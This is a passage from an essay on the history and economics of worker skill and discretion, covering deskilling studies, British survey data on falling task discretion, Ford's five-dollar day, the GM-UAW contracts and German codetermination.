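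The journalist James Fallows admired Noble's history of the machines but was not convinced that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of skill. Replying to a letter in The New York Review of Books in December 1984, he called the book "a mixture of the masterful and the overstated". This is a fair criticism of its tone, but Noble writes in his preface that technology offers a range of possibilities from which people choose, and at Lynn the operators kept much of their skill because GE could not do without it.

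The letter came from B. Kuttner, president of a tool-and-die company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small batches of parts to order. Nine in ten tool-and-die firms had fewer than fifty employees. The machines suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, too many to cut by hand and too few to justify a special machine. Kuttner had never seen a shop adopt them successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge of planning the cuts as well as making them. That machinist gained both ability and control. Kuttner agreed that aerospace firms had separated planning from cutting but thought those firms were not typical.

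Fallows doubted Kuttner's numbers. In a 1983 survey by the trade magazine *American Machinist*, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, the same as their share of all machine tools. Small plants were catching up as prices fell. Kuttner had probably described the small shops correctly but overestimated how many of the machines they owned.

### Who wrote the programs

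Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, tested this kind of disagreement with a national survey. In 1986–87 she asked production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 industries whether shop-floor workers did any programming. Workers had the most opportunity to program in small plants owned by small firms, even after she allowed for differences in technology and markets. Kuttner was right that size mattered. A likely reason is that a shop with ten people has no planning office to send the work to. The managers may have counted small corrections to a tape as programming.

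Training also affected who got the work. *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining* (Martin and Beach, 1992) compared 45 machinists, operators and engineers and found that those who had first learned on the job were less likely to be involved in programming. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that a shop could keep programming on the floor and still leave out some of its experienced workers. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of lecture notes on Noble's work, Norwegian law required firms to involve unions when they brought in new technology, and the operators in the Norwegian case all trained as programmers.

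Overall, the machines seem to have changed skill less than either side expected. Keefe (1991) followed 57 machining jobs in the American machinery industry through thirty years of numerical control, and found that average skill had fallen by about 1% or had not changed significantly, depending on the measure. But in case studies of firms, the US Office of Technology Assessment found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one. Both findings could be true if some machinists took up programming while others only loaded the machine.

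Today a firm outside the factory may decide what machinists can change. Myers studied machinists whose employer had installed a machine-monitoring system. When they objected to its categories for lost time, the supplier's support representative could change a setting. Their complaints about surveillance and who could see the data were not resolved at first, because the supplier would have had to reprogram the product. Over the next ten months, the machinists gained a direct but infrequent way to reach the product's designers.

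## What the records show about skill and discretion at work

Keefe's 57 machining jobs hardly changed in skill over thirty years, but they all belonged to one trade, and Braverman's claim was about work in general. Economists have since tested that claim against a government study of factory tasks, English parish registers, American censuses and a survey that has followed British workers since 1986. Most of these sources record job titles, which indicate skill only roughly and don't show how much control workers have. Only the British survey records workers' own reports of how much say they have.

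### Making shoes by hand and by machine

In 1894 the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to investigate how machinery was affecting workers and output. For each of 672 products, his agents compared a workshop using old hand methods with a factory using the most modern machines. They listed every step, who did it and how long it took. The results came out in 1899, and Wright thought them too complicated for anybody to add up. Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised the tables and added them up in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019).

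One of the articles was 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. A shoemaker working by hand did all 72 steps himself. He spent 54 minutes per pair carving the lasts, the wooden forms on which he shaped the shoes. The factory bought its lasts from a specialist, split the work into 173 steps and used steam power for 80 of them. Wright's agents noted which hand and factory steps matched, so we can compare, for example, the two ways of cutting out the linings.

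In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode used 4,398 of these matched operations, from 550 manufactured goods. On average, the factory took 17% of the time that handwork did. They sorted the workers' job titles into white-collar workers, skilled manual workers, semi-skilled workers and labourers, a scheme that goes back to Alba Edwards, the census official whose "semi-skilled" category Braverman distrusted. They counted an operation as deskilled if semi-skilled workers and labourers did more of it in the factory than they had by hand.

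By that measure, 36% of the operations were deskilled. The share is this low only because less skilled people had already done more than half of the operations by hand. The counts imply that about three-quarters of the operations that skilled workers had done alone passed entirely to less skilled workers. The real loss may have been larger, because the scheme counts both craftsmen's helpers and machine hands as semi-skilled. Machine hands usually had less to learn than helpers, who might have become craftsmen one day.

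Machinery explains little of this deskilling. Factory owners chose which operations to mechanise, so comparing the mechanised ones with the rest could mislead. Atack and colleagues instead took the main verb from each description of the hand work, such as "cutting", "sewing" or "overseeing". A team member who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs by whether machines of the time could have done the task, without looking at the study itself. Using this classification, they estimated that powered machinery raised the chance that an operation was deskilled by about 10 percentage points. As 55% of the factory operations used power, machinery accounts for about 5.6 of the 35.7 deskilled operations in every hundred, or 16%.

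Skilled workers' share of the work fell even in operations that factories did not mechanise, from 42% to 18%, compared with a fall from 44% to 8% in those they did. The average worker in a hand workshop did 49% of the steps in making a product, while the average factory worker did 9%. When Atack and colleagues included this difference in their calculation, it accounted for about 45% of the deskilling, and machinery for 8%. They do not claim that the 45% is a causal effect, because they could not separate the division of labour from other differences between factories and workshops.

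This supports Braverman's view that employers took skill out of jobs mainly by reorganising them, but it is much weaker evidence that they did so to gain control. The typical factory made about fifteen times as much of the product as the workshop, and the factories with the largest production runs tended to divide the work most finely. Railways and canals had opened up bigger markets, and Babbage's saving on wages would have been reason enough to divide the work.

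The study probably overstates how far manufacturing as a whole had changed, because Wright told his agents to compare the most primitive hand methods with the most advanced factories. For about three-quarters of the goods, the agents had to rely on people who had once made them by hand, and one case dated from 1813. The analysis also leaves out tasks that did not exist in the workshop, such as maintaining the machines, and some of these needed skill. The agents did not collect prices or revenues, so we cannot tell how much the saved time lowered the price of shoes and how much it raised the owners' profits.

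### Labourers and steam engines in England

In England, the loss of skill seems to have begun before most people worked near steam engines. In *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, de Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015) graded by skill the jobs of over 30,000 men in the marriage, baptism and burial registers of 26 parishes between 1550 and 1850. The share in unskilled work rose from 20% in the late sixteenth century to 39% in the early nineteenth, mostly after 1700. Among manual workers, the unskilled share rose from 24% to 42%, while the mix of skills in white-collar jobs hardly changed.

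Skill declined in farming as well as in industry. In Gainsborough, for example, landowners combined small holdings into large farms, and a few substantial farmers and many hired labourers replaced the husbandmen and cottagers who had worked small plots. A man who went from running his own few acres to working for wages on someone else's land lost a good deal of control over his work, even though no new machine was involved.

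The clergymen who kept the registers recorded an occupation for only 13% of the men in the first fifty years but for 69% in the last fifty. If they recorded only the more respectable trades at first and everyone's later, the share of labourers would appear to rise even if it had not changed. De Pleijt and Weisdorf therefore repeated the analysis using only years in which at least 95% of the men had a recorded occupation, and the unskilled share still rose. Their figures also fit the scattered national estimates that survive from 1688 onwards. These checks make the trend believable, although the 26 parishes are a tiny part of England.

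A year later, the same two historians and a colleague seemed to find the opposite in *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution* (De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, 2016). They graded the jobs of 2.6 million men listed in baptism registers between 1813 and 1820, and compared counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800. Counties with more engines had fewer unskilled men and more skilled ones, especially mechanics such as engineers and instrument makers. In Hertfordshire, which had no engines, 60% of the men were unskilled, compared with about 30% in industrial Cheshire.

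Skilled places might have attracted engines, so the study also used the location of coal-bearing rock, which was fixed by geology and made engines cheap to run. The result held, including when the study allowed for mills and blast furnaces, though coal may have affected local jobs in other ways. Engines had no clear effect on overall literacy, but they widened the literacy gap between men and women.

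Both findings can be true because one compares different dates and the other compares different places at a single date. Imagine two counties, each with 1,000 men, 200 of them unskilled in 1700. By 1815 the farming county has 480 unskilled men and the coal county, which has the steam engines, has 300. The unskilled share of the two together has risen from 20% to 39%, but the coal county has fewer unskilled men than the farming county. The coal county lost skill too, but more slowly. The steam study covers only one date, so it can't show whether real counties with engines also lost skill.

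The grading also favours industrial counties, because it ranks weavers above labourers and counts spinners as skilled industrial workers. A farm labourer who moved to a spinning mill would therefore count as having gained skill, although he might now have to keep pace with a machine all day. This may fairly describe what he had learned, but it would miss any change in how much he could decide.

### Fewer craftsmen, more clerks

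*Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) uses census data to show that American manufacturing "hollowed out" between 1850 and 1910. Skilled manual workers' share of the manufacturing workforce fell by 17 percentage points, while the share of machine operatives and labourers rose by 7 points. White-collar jobs accounted for most of the remaining growth, since larger factories needed more managers and clerks. A few skilled manual workers stayed on to look after the machines. One sewing-machine factory of the time employed 57 people, three of them machinists who made dies and kept the machinery in order.

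In the economy as a whole, though, low-skilled work became less common over the same period. Factories took on more operatives, but farm labourers made up a smaller share of the country's workers. Professional, technical and managerial jobs grew, and the share of middle-skilled jobs stayed about the same. Braverman was therefore right about factories, but he would have been wrong to assume that the average American was doing less skilled work than before.

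Workers may have lost control even though the middle group stayed steady. Katz and Margo put skilled craftsmen, clerks, sales workers and people who ran farms in that group, so its size did not change if a farmer's son became an invoice clerk instead of a farmer. The father had decided what to plant and when to start work, but the son might have had no similar say over his own job.

In the twentieth century, new machinery began to increase demand for skilled workers. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz traced the change to electric power and to factories that processed materials in batches or in a continuous flow. Katz and Margo report that demand for educated workers grew faster than demand for the less educated in every decade of the century, except possibly the 1940s. From the late 1980s, the share of jobs with middling pay shrank again as computers took over much routine office work, while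 the shares of the best-paid and worst-paid jobs grew.

Economists generally measure this skill upgrading by schooling or job title. Neither measure would show how little discretion highly trained employees had when they worked by the rule book in the previous century's large firms. Finding out whether skill and control rose together requires measuring them separately in the same workforce.

### More qualified workers with less say

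The British Skills and Employment Survey covers both the skills people's jobs need and the control they have at work. Researchers have run it eight times since 1986, interviewing people at home. *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports the answers about skills, and Gallie and colleagues report the findings on control. Duncan Gallie also described some longer trends in an April 2025 article for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement.

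| Share of people surveyed who | Earlier years | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| would need a degree-level qualification to get their job now | 20% (1986), 31% (2006) | 46% |
| had more than six months' training for their type of work | 32% (1986), 41% (2006) | 33% |
| had high task discretion | 62% (1992), 44% (2012) | 34% |
| had a lot of influence over decisions that affected their work | 37% (2001), 30% (2017) | 28% |

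The share of jobs needing a degree more than doubled over 38 years, while the share of employees with high discretion almost halved over 32 years. More skilled workers still had more discretion in any given year. But between 2017 and 2024, managers and professionals lost about as much discretion as the least skilled workers, and they lost the most influence over wider decisions. Discretion fell especially sharply in caring and sales jobs, and among women, who do more of those jobs.

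The first row of the table may exaggerate the rise in skill. Employers can ask for a degree because more applicants have one, which makes an unchanged job look more skilled. The training figures suggest that this happened to some extent, because almost the same share of jobs needed long training in 2024 as in 1986. Since 1997, about half of workers have said that it took them more than six months to learn to do their job well.

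Other answers suggest that jobs did become more demanding. By 2024, nearly eight in ten workers said that computing skills were essential or very important in their job, and the share who said the same of reading and writing had risen from 49% in 2017 to 58%. The share who said they did not have enough opportunity to use their knowledge and skills fell from 18% in 2001 to 9% in 2024. Skill probably rose, but by less than the number of degrees suggests.

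### How far to trust the fall in discretion

The score for task discretion is the average of the four answers described earlier, on effort, choice of tasks, methods and quality standards. An answer of "a great deal" scores 4, "a fair amount" 3, "not much" 2 and "not much at all" 1. The researchers round the average, and only people with a rounded score of 4 count as having high discretion.

Suppose the bank clerk from the earlier example would have answered 4, 3, 4 and 4 before the new system. Her average of 3.75 rounds to 4. If the system cuts her influence over how she handles a case to 2 and over standards to 3, her average drops to 3 and she leaves the high group. Another clerk might drop from 3 to 1 without affecting the headline figure. The fall from 44% to 34% therefore shows how much the share of people near the top of the scale shrank. The other 66% may still have had some say.

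Self-reported discretion may also depend on workers' expectations, since a graduate may expect more freedom than a school-leaver and so rate the same job lower. If so, reported discretion would fall as the workforce became better educated, even if employers changed nothing. This could explain part of the trend. But if graduates had merely become harder to please, they would probably also have complained more that their skills were wasted, whereas those complaints halved.

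Only 32% of the people selected for the 2024 survey took part, and they could differ from those who did not. With samples of around 3,000, chance would seldom move the share reporting high discretion by more than about three points. If that share had really stayed at 44%, it would have to be about 49% among the people who did not take part, compared with 34% among those who did. That is a large gap, and the researchers had already weighted the answers for age, sex and occupation. The 2024 survey also interviewed up to two people at each address instead of one, but this is unlikely to account for a ten-point fall.

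Discretion had already fallen between 1992 and 2001, and again between 2012 and 2017, before Brexit and Covid-19 disrupted work between the 2017 and 2024 surveys. Gallie describes the latest fall as an almost straight continuation of the one that began in 2012. The pandemic cannot have started that decline, but it may have helped to keep it going, perhaps by leading employers to impose more rules on carers and shop staff.

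If the mix of jobs shifted towards graduate work, that shift cannot explain the fall either. For example, if 50% of people in graduate jobs and 30% of everybody else had high discretion, growth in graduate jobs from 30% to 46% of the total would raise the overall share with high discretion from 36% to 39%. The actual share fell, so discretion must have fallen within the same kinds of job, and by more than the overall figure did.

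Employers generally do not seem to have passed decisions to teams instead of individuals. The share of employees working in teams rose from 43% in 2001 to 62% in 2024, but only about a third of team members said their team had much influence over how it worked. The share of all employees in teams with that much influence fell from 22% to 15% between 2017 and 2024. Only 7% were in teams that also had a real say over their own members, leaders or targets.

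In 2024, 74% of employees had consultative meetings, the highest share in the series, but employees' influence over decisions had fallen, as the table shows. Across the period, about half of employees thought such meetings were mainly a way for managers to pass information down. An employer can therefore add a formal channel for opinions while its staff lose influence, and counting the meetings would make participation appear to rise.

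The survey cannot show that the rise in skill caused the loss of discretion. Discretion held steady between 2001 and 2012 while demand for degrees kept growing, so the two did not always change together. Each round of the survey also has new respondents, so nobody in it reports having lost anything. A 25-year-old who started work in 2022 might describe a closely supervised job without knowing that it used to be freer. A loss could go unnoticed in this way even though it is clear in the figures.

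The loss still matters to people. In 2024, 64% of employees with high discretion were completely or very satisfied with their jobs, compared with 46% of the others. Part of that gap may exist because better jobs have both more discretion and higher pay. Gallie and colleagues also cite research that found people in high-pressure jobs with little control had on average a 30% higher risk of heart disease than those with more control. Gallie concluded that somebody urgently needs to investigate why employers have cut discretion.

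### Software that informs and software that connects

New technology is an obvious possible explanation, but different kinds of technology can move decisions toward workers or away from them. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives the examples of a nurse and an ambassador. A nurse with good diagnostic information can now treat many patients who once needed a doctor. An ambassador once had to settle matters of war and peace alone, because consulting the government at home took too long. Now that consulting is easy, ambassadors decide much less.

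Their theory is that a firm compares the cost of enabling a worker to solve a problem with the cost of having the worker ask a manager. In a simplified form, it is cheaper to let the worker decide when

$$a < f \times h \times m$$

where $a$ is the yearly cost of teaching the worker to deal with one kind of problem, $f$ is how often it comes up in a year, $h$ is how many hours a manager needs to answer each question, and $m$ is the cost of an hour of the manager's time.

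Suppose a bank spends £100 a year to teach a clerk to judge late-wage cases, which come up 50 times a year. If the clerk called a manager each time instead, each call would take ten minutes at £30 an hour, or £250 a year. The bank teaches the clerk. Then it installs a messaging system that cuts each call to three minutes. Asking now costs £75 a year, so the bank stops teaching clerks to judge these cases and makes them ask. If it later buys software that shows clerks the relevant facts and cuts the cost of teaching to £40, letting them decide becomes cheaper again. All of this can happen without anyone at the bank wanting power over the clerks.

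Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked who decided what. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. The researchers then matched the answers with a commercial database of the software each firm used.

Workers had more say over their pace and tasks in firms that used computer-aided design and manufacturing software, which helps people on the factory floor solve production problems themselves. Plant managers had more say in firms with software that combined data on orders, stocks and finance. In firms with intranets, which are private networks linking a firm's sites, headquarters made more of the decisions and plant managers made fewer. Workers in those firms also seemed to have less autonomy, but that result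 was not statistically significant, so the evidence that communication technology reduces autonomy is stronger for managers than for workers.

Firms that already trusted their staff might have been more eager to buy certain software. To check for this with the data software, the researchers looked at how far firms were from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading supplier, is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have such software and also gave their plant managers more autonomy, which suggests that the software made a difference. The researchers had no similar check for the software that workers used.

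The estimated effects on workers were small. A 60% increase in the use of design and manufacturing software would raise workers' autonomy by about 1.6%, and the same increase in intranets would reduce it by about 0.8%. The answers came from plant managers, who may think workers have more freedom than the workers think they have. Even so, only about one in ten managers said that workers mostly set their own pace. The software data came from 2000 to 2006, when discretion in Britain was holding steady. That could be because the two kinds of software roughly cancelled each other out, or because neither mattered very much.

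## Higher pay in exchange for managerial authority

The British survey shows that workers have less say than they used to, but not whether they accepted this in return for something else. American car makers openly offered such an exchange. At Ford in 1914 and General Motors in 1950, workers got more money while managers kept control over what to make and how.

### Ford's five-dollar day

In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had 450 employees, who assembled cars from parts made by other firms. The parts rarely fitted, so Ford needed skilled metalworkers to file and shape them. It then settled on a single design, the Model T, and began making parts precise enough to fit without filing. By 1913, when it installed its first moving assembly lines, it had about 14,000 workers and was making more than twenty times as many cars as in 1908. A student who worked there some years later reported that most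 jobs took five to ten minutes to learn.

Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, report that 50,448 people left Ford in 1913, when its workforce averaged 13,623. This was a turnover rate of 370%, in a city where 200% was common. Most of them never formally quit but just stopped turning up. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent, so foremen had to fill 1,300 or 1,400 places with people who did not know the job.

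Ford had therefore reduced its workers' discretion before it raised their pay, so higher pay cannot have kept them from noticing the loss at the time. The departures suggest that some people leave when they lose discretion and get nothing in return, but Ford's workers had other reasons too. John Lee, Ford's first personnel manager, investigated in the summer of 1913 and blamed long hours, low wages, bad housing, poor conditions in the workshops and, perhaps most of all, the foremen. In October Ford raised pay by 15% and stopped foremen from sacking people at will. Turnover fell that month but then seems to have risen again.

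On 5 January 1914, Ford announced that it would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise qualifying workers' minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5. Their hourly pay rose 140%, from 26 cents to 62½ cents. A week later, 12,000 men gathered outside the plant in a blizzard to ask for work, and the police turned a fire hose on them.

According to Stephen Meyer's history *The Five Dollar Day* (SUNY Press), Ford called half of the five dollars "wages" and the other half "profits", and paid the profits only to workers who met its standards of efficiency and home life. A new Sociological Department sent 150 inspectors to workers' houses to check that the houses were clean and uncrowded and that the workers saved money and did not drink or gamble too much. A worker who failed could recover all the withheld money if he improved within thirty days. Women and most men under 22 did not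 qualify, and the company later also required six months' service. Lee wrote that 69% of workers qualified within the first six months and 90% by the middle of 1916.

Ford gained a say over matters that employers had generally left to workers, such as how they spent their wages. The company said that workers seemed to welcome its advice, but with $2.50 a day at stake, they had good reason to appear pleased to inspectors. Ford did not hide the inspections, though, and many workers may have thought the extra money was large enough to be worth being inspected for.

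### Did Ford pay an efficiency wage?

An efficiency wage is pay above what an employer needs to offer to fill its jobs. It raises profits because better-paid workers quit less, work harder or feel more loyal. If Ford paid one, the five dollars a day was partly payment for accepting how Ford ran the factory.

Ford was paying more than it needed to. Before the rise, people were already queuing for jobs at its gate, and it was not trying to attract more skilled workers. After the rise, turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, and absenteeism fell from 10% to 2.5%. Profits rose from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914, although the company had expected the plan to cost $10 million.

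Savings on turnover explain little of this. Raff and Summers write the daily cost of a worker as

$$C = w + (i + q)T$$

where $w$ is the daily wage, $i$ is the daily interest rate (almost zero), $q$ is the share of workers who leave each day and $T$ is the cost of training a replacement. They estimated $T$ generously at $30. After allowing for the recession that was also making people cling to their jobs, they estimated that $q$ fell by 0.52 percentage points. The saving was $0.0052 \times 30$, or about 16 cents a day, against a rise of $2.66, so lower turnover paid for about 6% of the extra wages.

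Most of the money must have come from higher output per worker. Lee reportedly calculated that the plan raised wages by 105% but labour costs by only 35%, which implies that each worker produced about 50% more. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled managers saying that workers on twice the pay should do twice the work, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Some of the gain probably came from the new machinery, which arrived at about the same time.

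Raff and Summers concluded that the case broadly supports efficiency-wage theory, though not perfectly. Efficiency wages are supposed to help when an employer cannot easily see who is slacking, but anyone could see an absent worker or a stalled line. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), Raff went further and called the efficiency-wage explanations implausible. He thought Ford was sharing its profits because it feared what workers might do together. Each worker on an assembly line depends on the ones before, so a slowdown in one place raises costs along the whole line.

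If Ford paid five dollars a day to avoid collective action, the deal was better for workers than it first appears. It would mean they had some power as a group, even though each of them was easy to replace. But they had no union to use that power for anything other than pay.

### Reuther asks to see the books

By 1945 the United Auto Workers (UAW) represented workers at General Motors (GM), and Walter Reuther, who led the union's negotiations with the company, wanted a say over more than wages. He demanded a 30% raise without any increase in car prices. TIME's *Finish Fight?* explains that the union wanted to keep take-home pay at its wartime level. A worker who had put in 48 hours a week, with the last eight at time and a half, earned 52 hours' pay. To earn as much in 40 hours, he would need 30% more per hour.

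The union admitted that GM might not be able to afford this at existing prices, but it wanted the company to open its books and prove it. GM refused. Its negotiator, Harry Coen, told the union that car prices were "none of your damned business" (transcript in History Matters, *GM Rejects Reuther's Call to "Open the Books"*). GM's president, Charles Wilson, said the company did not open its books even to its stockholders, according to Erber (1946), a socialist writer who supported the union's demand.

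Coen also argued that the men on the picket lines cared nothing about the books. Reuther agreed that they wouldn't care if they got a satisfactory rise, but said that if the company claimed it could not pay, a worker would want to see the books to find out why. Both men were guessing at what workers thought, and both had reasons to guess as they did, but Reuther's answer is plausible. Most people don't want to read a company's accounts for their own sake, but they may want to when the company uses those accounts to justify refusing them something.

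The strike lasted from November 1945 to March 1946 and involved about 200,000 workers by the government's count. They won a raise of 18½ cents an hour, the same as at General Electric, but the union got no role in setting prices. *UAW Initiates Strike Against General Motors* puts the raise at 17.5%, which implies that they had been earning about $1.06 an hour. A worker who lost sixteen weeks' pay gave up nearly $680, which the raise would have taken almost two years to make up. Steelworkers and electrical workers had already settled for similar percentages.

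### The Treaty of Detroit

Reuther became president of the UAW in 1946. In 1948 GM agreed to link wages to the cost of living and to raise them by 3 cents an hour every year as productivity improved. In May 1950 the two sides signed a five-year contract that extended these terms. *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* notes that *Fortune* called the arrangement the "Treaty of Detroit", and that the union, which had earlier sought a voice in production and investment, now limited its demands to wages and benefits.

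The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* reported the terms that August. GM would raise wages by 4 cents an hour in each of the five years, and would adjust them every three months by 1 cent for each 1.14-point change in the Bureau's price index. Workers who retired at 65 after 25 years would get $100 a month, including Social Security. New employees would have to join the union within 90 days but could leave it after a year. Both sides gave up the right to bargain further about anything until 1955.

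For a line worker on $1.70 an hour, roughly the industry average at the time, the five annual rises came to 20 cents. The price index stood at about 170, so a 10% rise in prices would add 17 points to the index and another 15 cents to his wage, almost the 17 cents he would need to keep up. By the last year he would be earning $2.05, which would buy nearly 10% more than his old wage. The union's president valued the full gains from its new contracts at 35 cents an hour by the final year, or $700 over 2,000 hours of work (Reuther 1951, *Report to the Membership*).

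GM kept almost every decision about the business. EBSCO's *General Motors and the UAW Introduce the COLA Clause* describes the 1948 contract as trading a cost-of-living allowance for labour peace and "management's right to control the company". More than seventy years later, the eighth paragraph of the UAW's (2023) contract with GM still makes the products, plant locations, production schedules and manufacturing methods "solely and exclusively the responsibility of the Corporation". Workers can file a grievance about production standards, meaning how much work the company expects from them, but they have no equivalent right to contest which car they build, what it costs or whether GM should build it in another state.

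The union later regained a little of this authority, after workers had learned that good wages were of little use if their plant closed. *UAW GM 070722 Phase I Opinion Award* (Eischen, 2023), an arbitration ruling in a dispute between the union and GM, traces back to 1987 a side letter that limits GM's right to close or sell plants while a contract is in force.

GM's workers had never controlled prices or products. In the 1950 contract they gave up their claim to that control, and the union's leaders certainly knew what they were giving up, having led a strike over it four years earlier. It is harder to tell what the members thought. *GM Contract Goes Into Effect Following Heavy Approval Vote* (1950), in the union's newspaper, the *United Automobile Worker*, reported strong support, but members could only vote for or against the whole package. Chrysler's workers had just spent 100 days on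 strike over pensions, which must have made GM's offer look attractive.

The contract was also less fixed than it looked, because workers who had signed away the right to bargain could still get GM to bargain about money. When the union asked for more in 1952, GM did not have to reopen the contract and, as TIME's *Wages & Salaries* reported, was in no hurry to reply. But in May 1953 it agreed to higher wages, an annual rise of 5 cents and a pension of $137.50 a month, according to MotorCities, a heritage organisation.

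### Did car workers choose the trade?

The best-known study of how car workers saw this exchange is *The Affluent Worker*, published in 1968 and 1969. In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Goldthorpe and David Lockwood, with Frank Bechhofer and Jennifer Platt, interviewed 229 well-paid manual workers in Luton, England. Some worked on the assembly lines at Vauxhall, which GM owned, and others at a ball-bearing factory and a chemical plant.

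The car assemblers disliked much about their work, especially its monotony, but they generally thought well of Vauxhall as an employer. Many of the men in the study had left jobs with more variety or independence because Luton paid better. The researchers called this an instrumental attitude to work, meaning that the men saw their jobs mainly as a way to earn money for their families. The men joined the union for much the same reason and rarely went to branch meetings.

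These workers therefore knew about the trade-off and chose it, at least as far as the job itself was concerned. Unlike the younger workers in the British survey, they could compare the assembly line with work they had done before. Many of the men in Luton accepted dull jobs despite having seen better ones, whereas Taylor's critics often assume that workers accept such jobs because nobody has shown them anything better.

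However, the study left out people who had refused the trade. Someone who cared most about interesting work would probably not have moved to Luton, or would have left Vauxhall before the researchers arrived. The men who stayed may also have learned to care mainly about pay because the job offered nothing else. Researchers cannot fully separate these explanations by asking people what they want from work after years on an assembly line.

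Their contentment also depended on thinking that the pay was fair. In October 1966, after the interviews, a report circulated at Vauxhall that the company had made about £900 profit per worker and sent it to GM in the United States. Workers poured out of the factory, some singing "The Red Flag", and tried to storm the offices. The sociologist Robin Blackburn used the episode to attack the study. The episode is consistent with the finding that the men worked for money, since they were angry about money. It also fits what Reuther had told Coen, that workers who care little about the company's books may care a great deal once they suspect their share is too small. The men in Luton knew the work was boring when they accepted it, but apparently didn't know how much the company earned from it.

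### How a few workers could stop General Motors

Assembly-line factories also gave workers a new kind of power, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they simply lost control. On 30 December 1936, workers at two GM body plants in Flint, Michigan, stopped work and refused to leave. One plant held dies, the heavy steel tools for pressing body panels, that GM needed for many of its cars. On 1 February the strikers also seized the plant that made Chevrolet's engines. Only a small fraction of GM's workers occupied the buildings, but by early February the company had almost stopped making cars.

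A hypothetical company shows why this worked. It has 200,000 workers, makes 5,000 cars a day and earns $100 on each. One plant with 4,000 workers makes all its engines. If they strike, they lose $24,000 a day in wages, at $6 each, while the company loses $500,000. If the company instead consisted of fifty separate workshops that each built whole cars, a strike by the 4,000 workers in one of them would stop only 100 cars a day, a loss of $10,000. In both cases, the strikers' power depends on their place in the production process, not on their skill.

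Staying inside also protected the strikers from their greatest weakness, which was that they were easy to replace. A company can quickly fill a job that takes ten minutes to learn, but not while the strikers are sitting next to the machine. Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, sent the National Guard to keep order but refused to use it to evict them. In February 1937, after six weeks, GM recognised the UAW as the bargaining agent for its members and promised not to discriminate against them. By the middle of that year the union had nearly 400,000 members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

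Workers gained more than money from this. Reuther's 1951 report included a letter from a man retiring from Chrysler's Dodge forge, where he had started in 1919. He added up his pay rises and pension, then listed gains he could not price. The union had held down the speed of the work, made sure the company called laid-off workers back in turn, and obtained decent treatment from supervisors. The union chose to print the letter, so it is hardly neutral evidence, but these are real gains in control over the rules and terms of work. He presumably lacked them in 1919, when the plant was less tightly organised.

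This makes gains and losses of control hard to add up. A skilled metalworker in 1908 had a great deal of say over his task but could not have stopped the company alone, whereas a line worker in 1950 had almost no say over his task but belonged to a union that could. Using that power to get higher pay rather than a different kind of job was partly the union's choice.

The power was also fragile. It depended on a governor who would not use troops to clear the plants, and on GM having only one source for important parts. In 1939 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could sack sit-down strikers. GM could also build a second engine plant somewhere else, because the union had left decisions about plant location to the company. Workers have this power only while the company needs them to make cars, and AI could remove that need.

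### Workers on the board

German workers gained some of the authority that Reuther had asked for and failed to get. Under codetermination, firms with 500 to 2,000 employees must let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors managers. In larger firms workers elect half, but shareholders have the casting vote. At any workplace with at least five employees, workers may also elect a works council, which shares decisions about matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures. About 40% of German workers have one.

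In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a firm would consume its assets, that investors would stay away, and that the country would become poorer. If they were right, managers had to keep control for workers' pay to keep rising.

A change in German law made it possible to test this. Stock corporations formed before 10 August 1994 had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers, while those formed later had to do so only if they had more than 500 employees. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared firms formed just before and just after that date and found no effect on wages, on inequality within the firm or on the share of revenue that went to workers. The estimates rule out a wage gain of more than about 4%, whereas American union members typically earn 10–20% more than similar non-members.

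Investment did not fall either. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study reports that firms with worker representatives had 40–50% more capital in the long run. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) more cautiously describes these firms' capital intensity as, if anything, slightly higher. Either way, the prediction that investors would stay away was wrong for this kind of representation.

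Results are similar in other countries. In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, which often meant information and discussion rather than votes. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. Evidence from large French firms after 2015 resembles the German findings, even though French industrial relations are much more hostile. Firms also don't seem to keep their workforces just below the size at which these laws apply, as they probably would if they found worker representatives a serious burden.

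It is less clear whether workers felt more influential, and Jäger and Schoefer still list workers' sense of voice and dignity among the open questions. Their Finnish study with Jarkko Harju found at most small improvements in how people rated their jobs, and no fall in the number who quit. One likely reason is that the board seats gave workers little power. Worker representatives are almost always in a minority, so shareholders can outvote them, and many European workers already had informal ways to influence decisions.

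These results address Jensen and Meckling's argument better than Reuther's. A firm can let workers see its plans and argue about them without investing less, so GM probably had less to fear from opening its books than it thought. But shareholders can always win the vote on these boards, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if workers could change the plans. German works councils come closer to having that power, because managers need their agreement on some matters, including how the company monitors its staff. The 1994 reform changed only the boards, so it can't show what difference the councils' veto makes.

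## Consumer choice without a say in production

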